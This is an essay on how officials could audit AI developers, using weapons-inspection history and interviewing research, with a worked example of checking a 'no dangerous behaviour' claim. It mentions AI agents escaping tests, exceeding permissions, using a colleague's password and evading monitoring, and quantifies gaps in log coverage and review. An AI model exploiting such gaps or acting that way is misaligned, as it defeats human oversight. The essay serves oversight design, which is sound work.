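South Africa showed that a country can convince inspectors it has given up its weapons. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA could talk to people who had worked on the programme and study the operating records of the plant that had enriched the uranium. Inspectors could therefore compare how much uranium the plant should have produced with how much South Africa still had. They found no reason to think its declaration was incomplete. UNMOVIC notes that the inspections went ahead without incident because South Africa had admitted its past programme and invited inspectors to verify its account.

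Unlike Iraq, South Africa had kept the records that mattered most, its staff were free to help, and its government wanted the world to believe it. The comparison can't show which difference was decisive. But willing staff would have found it much harder to convince the IAEA without the plant's records, because people rarely remember exact quantities from a decade earlier.

### What applies to AI companies

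A company lawyer or manager who sits in on an interview can have a similar effect to an Iraqi official, although employees have much less to fear. OpenAI's rule about assessors' contact with unapproved staff may do the same. This is a problem even for companies with nothing to hide, because officials can't rely much on reassuring answers from people who weren't free to raise concerns. Employees should be able to bring a lawyer who represents them rather than the company.

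Officials can also use outside records, as the inspectors did. An AI developer can edit its own reports, but its cloud providers, contractors and customers keep records too. Hugging Face's files, for example, helped show where the July attack came from.

AI developers should keep the records they may later need to prove their innocence. A developer that deletes its agents' transcripts after 30 days may never be able to show that an agent did not escape three months ago. A law could require developers to keep transcripts for a fixed period and to let an outsider examine any that relate to an incident before deleting them.

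Nobody can prove that no model has ever escaped from a test, so officials should instead ask a company which logs it searched, what period they cover and what kinds of escape its search would have caught. They can then test the search by adding 20 fake escapes to a copy of the logs. Finding no real escapes is fairly reassuring if the search catches 19 of the fakes, but means little if it catches only eight. The fakes need to be varied, though, or the test could share a blind spot with the search, as the inspectors' repeated visits to Al Hakam did.

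Some of the Iraqi experience doesn't apply to AI companies. Iraqi scientists feared for their own lives and their families' safety, while an AI researcher mostly risks losing her job or visa, or being sued. Private interviews should therefore work better with AI researchers than they did in Baghdad, and officials could usually hold them away from the office without taking anyone abroad.

Inspectors found traces of VX on Iraqi equipment in 1997, at least six years after Iraq had made it. An AI developer's deleted log may leave no trace, and someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original. However, a computer can record every action an AI agent takes as it happens, so officials who get an intact log won't have to rely on people's memories, as inspectors may have to when they ask how many shells an army fired.

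## What experiments show about interviewing

The inspectors in Iraq could not check most of what scientists told them until after the war. Psychologists who study interviewing tell some people to lie, or show witnesses a staged event, so they already know the right answers and can count how often an interviewer gets them.

### Telling lies from truths

People are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute, half of them lies. Participants had no lie detector or records to check. On average, they were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of the truthful statements but only 47 percent of the lies.

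In 20 direct comparisons, police officers, judges, auditors and other professionals were not clearly better at judging honesty than people without such jobs. Across 108 studies, people's confidence in their judgments had no significant link with accuracy. An official's certainty after a meeting that a company's head of safety was honest is therefore very weak evidence of honesty.

Seeing the speaker didn't help people detect lies much. Bond and DePaulo found 50 studies that compared different ways of presenting statements. People who read a transcript, heard a recording, or both saw and heard the speaker did about equally well. Those who watched video without sound did worse, at about the level of guessing.

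One reason is that liars don't behave very differently from honest people. Researchers have examined 158 possible signs of lying. Most had no connection with lying, and the others were generally weak signs. Even so, people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018).

People's impressions can also count against honest speakers. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying (a correlation of 0.59). An engineer who hesitates because the true answer is complicated may therefore look more like a liar than a well-prepared executive does. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes another analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which people believed credible-seeming liars more often than honest speakers who seemed less credible. This is another reason not to let a company choose who answers an official's questions.

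Some critics object that the lies in these experiments are too trivial to tell us much. Bond and DePaulo reply that accuracy stays within a few points of 50 percent even in studies of high-stakes lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of their data, looks at another artificial feature of the experiments, the even split between lies and truths. Lies are presumably rarer in most interviews with officials, which makes reading faces even less useful. Suppose one statement in ten is a lie, and an official does as well as the people in these studies. She will suspect 47 percent of the lies and 39 percent of the truths, so the share of her suspicions that are correct is

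(0.1 × 0.47) / (0.1 × 0.47 + 0.9 × 0.39) ≈ 0.12.

If she had picked statements at random, it would have been 0.10.

People in these experiments also had to decide on the spot whether someone was lying. Bond and DePaulo point out that outside the laboratory, people usually discover lies days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else.

### Account first, evidence later

Interviewers can detect lies much better if they have evidence and don't reveal it too early. Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, studied 82 police trainees who interviewed 82 mock suspects, some lying and some telling the truth. Trainees who had learned to use the evidence strategically judged 85.4 percent of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1 percent for the others, which is close to the average that Bond and DePaulo found.

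The trained interviewers did better because the liars they questioned contradicted the evidence more often. *Police officers’ use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains why it matters when interviewers reveal evidence. A guilty suspect who doesn't know what evidence the interviewer has will typically contradict it, while an innocent suspect is usually forthcoming. If the interviewer reveals the evidence at the start, the guilty suspect can make up a story that fits.

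Suppose a cloud provider has given an official an alert showing that a developer's AI agent tried to open another customer's files on 14 May. If the official starts by showing the alert to a manager at the developer, he can say that his team looked into it and considered it harmless. She can instead start by asking him to describe every occasion in May when an agent exceeded its permissions, and then ask how he would have heard about one. She shows him the alert only after he has answered.

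If he left out 14 May, he may be hiding it, but he may also have forgotten it or never been told. The alert could also be wrong. Even at 85.4 percent accuracy, an interviewer makes many mistakes when lies are rare. If trained interviewers were equally accurate with liars and honest people, and one person in ten lied, the share of suspected liars who had really lied would be

(0.1 × 0.854) / (0.1 × 0.854 + 0.9 × 0.146) ≈ 0.39.

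About six in ten of the people suspected of lying would be honest. An official who finds a contradiction should therefore ask for more records, rather than accuse anyone because of it.

It's also unclear how much training would help in practice. Hartwig and colleagues' experiment was fairly small, and other training has achieved less. In one experiment, police investigators learned to ask unexpected questions about how suspects had planned what they claimed they would do. The trained investigators judged 65 percent of cases correctly and untrained ones 55 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

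### Helping people remember

Many engineers whom officials interview will not want to hide anything, but they may have forgotten something or thought it too minor to mention. Psychologists developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help crime witnesses with this problem. The interviewer asks witnesses to picture the scene again, report everything they remember, even if it seems trivial, and go through the events in a different order. The interviewer mostly asks open questions and avoids interrupting.

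*The cognitive interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) reviews 25 years of research on this technique. It found that people gave many more correct details in cognitive interviews than in standard ones, and slightly more incorrect details. In earlier research covering 55 comparisons and nearly 2,500 interviewees, about 85 percent of the details given in cognitive interviews were correct, compared with 82 percent in standard interviews.

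At these accuracy rates, a standard interview that produced 50 details would give an official 41 correct details and nine errors, while a cognitive interview that produced 80 would give her 68 correct details and 12 errors. She is better off with the longer account, but she can't tell which 12 details are wrong without checking the account.

Some of this benefit doesn't require an interviewer. Horry (2020) examined research on a written form, based on the cognitive interview, that witnesses fill in on their own. The form also tends to produce more details, both correct and incorrect, perhaps partly because people become more willing to write down things they are less sure about. That willingness is useful for early warning, which depends on tentative concerns. After an incident, a developer could ask everyone who was on duty to fill in a similar form before they discuss what happened with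 each other or with a lawyer.

*Are two interviews better than one?* found that witnesses remembered new details in a second cognitive interview, with little loss of overall accuracy. The number of correct details did not depend on whether the same person conducted both interviews. An official who leaves her job could therefore hand over an investigation to a colleague without losing much correct detail, provided the colleague understands the technology equally well.

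### When an interview makes judgements worse

Interviews can also make people's judgements less accurate. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to predict another student's grades for one semester. Each participant interviewed that student for 20 minutes and received background information, including the student's previous average, which they were told was the best statistical predictor. Most participants then predicted the grades of someone they hadn't met, using only the background information.

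The correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.31 when predictions were made after an interview, compared with 0.61 without one. Using the previous grade average as the prediction would have given a correlation of 0.65.

In some of the interviews, the student being interviewed secretly switched halfway through to answering yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question, which made the answers meaningless. The interviews went on much as before. These interviewers thought they had learned as much as the others did, because people can make a convincing story out of almost any set of answers.

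The finding that interviews make predictions worse is less certain than the finding that they create false confidence. The first experiment involved only seven sets of grades. In a second experiment, interviews did not make predictions significantly worse, though the effect was still significant when Dana and colleagues combined the two experiments.

Predicting grades is also quite different from asking a company which logs it searched. It is closer to making an overall judgement, such as whether a developer takes safety seriously. Because an official might easily make up her mind about this after a pleasant afternoon with the developer's staff, she should rely mainly on records of what the company did when safety was expensive, and use interviews to find out which records to read.

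Research on hiring shows that structured interviews, which use planned questions, predict job performance somewhat better than unstructured ones. But Dana and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list may miss an unusual fact that nobody thought to ask about. Finding such a fact may be an official's main reason for holding the interview, so she needs both planned questions and the freedom to follow up.

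### Video calls and visits

If officials learn so little from faces, they can hold many of their interviews by video. The evidence for this is indirect, since Bond and DePaulo covered research up to 2005, and most of the people in those studies judged recordings. They found that people who talked with a speaker were not significantly better at spotting lies than people who only observed, and were more inclined to believe the speaker. It may therefore help to have a colleague who wasn't at the meeting read the transcript before officials draw conclusions.

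Visits have other advantages. An engineer can open a log and show the official what she means. The official can also make sure that nobody else is listening, which is harder on a video call. This matters because denials made in front of an observer were weak evidence in Iraq. But an employee may speak more freely from home than in a meeting room where her manager can see her. Officials could examine the company's systems on site and hold confidential conversations elsewhere.

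### Questioning staff at AI companies

Most participants in these experiments were students or mock suspects talking about events that had just happened, and none were employees of AI companies. An engineer may have to remember months of work, and the company's lawyers may have helped her prepare. In controlled comparisons, Bond and DePaulo found that lies were somewhat harder to detect when people had time to prepare them. Colleagues may also give the same wrong answer in good faith because they all read it on the same dashboard. But officials will have more time to check the answers than most people in these experiments did.

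The experiments suggest how officials could word their questions in the regular interviews that Wasil and colleagues proposed:

- Abilities: "What is the most worrying thing you have seen a model do?" is a good opening question because it asks for a memory. The official can follow up by asking when it happened and where the company recorded it.
- Speed of research: An employee's estimate is more useful if she explains how she arrived at it. She could name a task that took a week last year, for example, and the official could look up how long it takes now.
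- Safety plans: The official can ask what the plan required the last time a test went badly, and what people did.
- Safety culture: "Is the culture good?" invites a vague impression. It would be better to ask when someone last tried to delay a release and what happened next.

Employees also need some protection if they are to answer frankly. Besides keeping company representatives out of the room, officials should first explain who will see their notes and whether anyone could use them in an enforcement case. They should also interview several people about each subject, including some who probably have nothing to add, so that the company can't easily work out who told them what.

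Officials should choose whom to interview. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies set rules on who may use their most advanced internal models and under what conditions. If a company keeps a list of these people, officials can pick names from it, perhaps partly at random.

### Checking a claim of "no dangerous behaviour"

Suppose a developer's quarterly summary says, "We saw no dangerous behaviour in internal use." An official interviews the head of monitoring and an engineer who runs AI agents on the company's research computers. She speaks to them separately and asks both the same questions, as bank examiners do with managers. She begins with an open question and lets each finish before asking about details.

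| Question | Head of monitoring | Engineer | Record to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would you have found out about dangerous behaviour? | Software reads the agents' logs, and reviewers look at what it flags | The same, but people also mention odd things in a chat channel | Messages in the channel |
| Who looked? | Two reviewers | Two at first, but one left in week six | Reviews, with names and dates |
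| At what share of the logs? | All of them | Not the research computers' logs, which go to a separate system | Number of sessions in each system |
| What would have counted as dangerous? | Copying model weights, switching off monitoring or breaking into another system | The same, but when an agent used a colleague's password, the company called it a software bug | The written definition and closed bug reports |
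| What did the summary leave out? | Nothing important | The first two weeks, before the monitoring software was running | The date it started |
| Who disagreed with the summary? | Nobody | A colleague wanted to include the password incident | Comments on earlier drafts |

The head of monitoring may have been honest throughout. He could believe that the software reads every log because its dashboard shows "100 percent", a figure that covers only the logs the software receives. The official doesn't need to judge his sincerity, because she can compare the number of sessions in the two systems.

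Suppose the records show 400,000 sessions in the quarter, of which the software read 320,000, or 80 percent. It flagged 1,600 of them, and the reviewers had time to look at a random quarter. The official also adds some fake incidents to a copy of the logs and finds that the software flags half of those it reads. If real incidents are as easy to spot as the fakes, the chance that a reviewer saw any particular dangerous session was

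0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1.

If an agent had behaved dangerously in ten sessions, and each session had an independent 10% chance of being reviewed, the probability that reviewers saw none of them would be 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The sentence in the summary could therefore be true despite those ten sessions.

Better reporting rules would have given the official some of this information without an interview. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that developers disclose which internal teams and outside organisations evaluate their models, and what resources and how many weeks or months those evaluators get. A similar rule for the internal use of models would show who monitored that use. A form could also include fields for the definition of dangerous behaviour, the date monitoring began and the share of logs it covered.

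But the head of monitoring would probably have made the same mistake about the share of logs on a form, because the company would have asked him to fill it in. Companies may also leave questions blank. In a questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), companies could choose "prefer not to answer" and skip the rest of the section. An interviewer who gets that reply can at least ask why.

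The password incident and the colleague's objection are the least likely to appear in a written report. The company had classified the incident as a bug, so it had no reason to list it under dangerous behaviour, and few companies would volunteer that an employee disagreed with the final text. The official learned about the incident by asking the engineer for an example of something that almost counted. She then needs the bug report to find out what the agent did and the comments on the draft to see who objected. If these records contradict the engineer's account, the official has lost a few hours. If they support it, she can ask the head of monitoring again how his team handled borderline cases before showing him the bug report.
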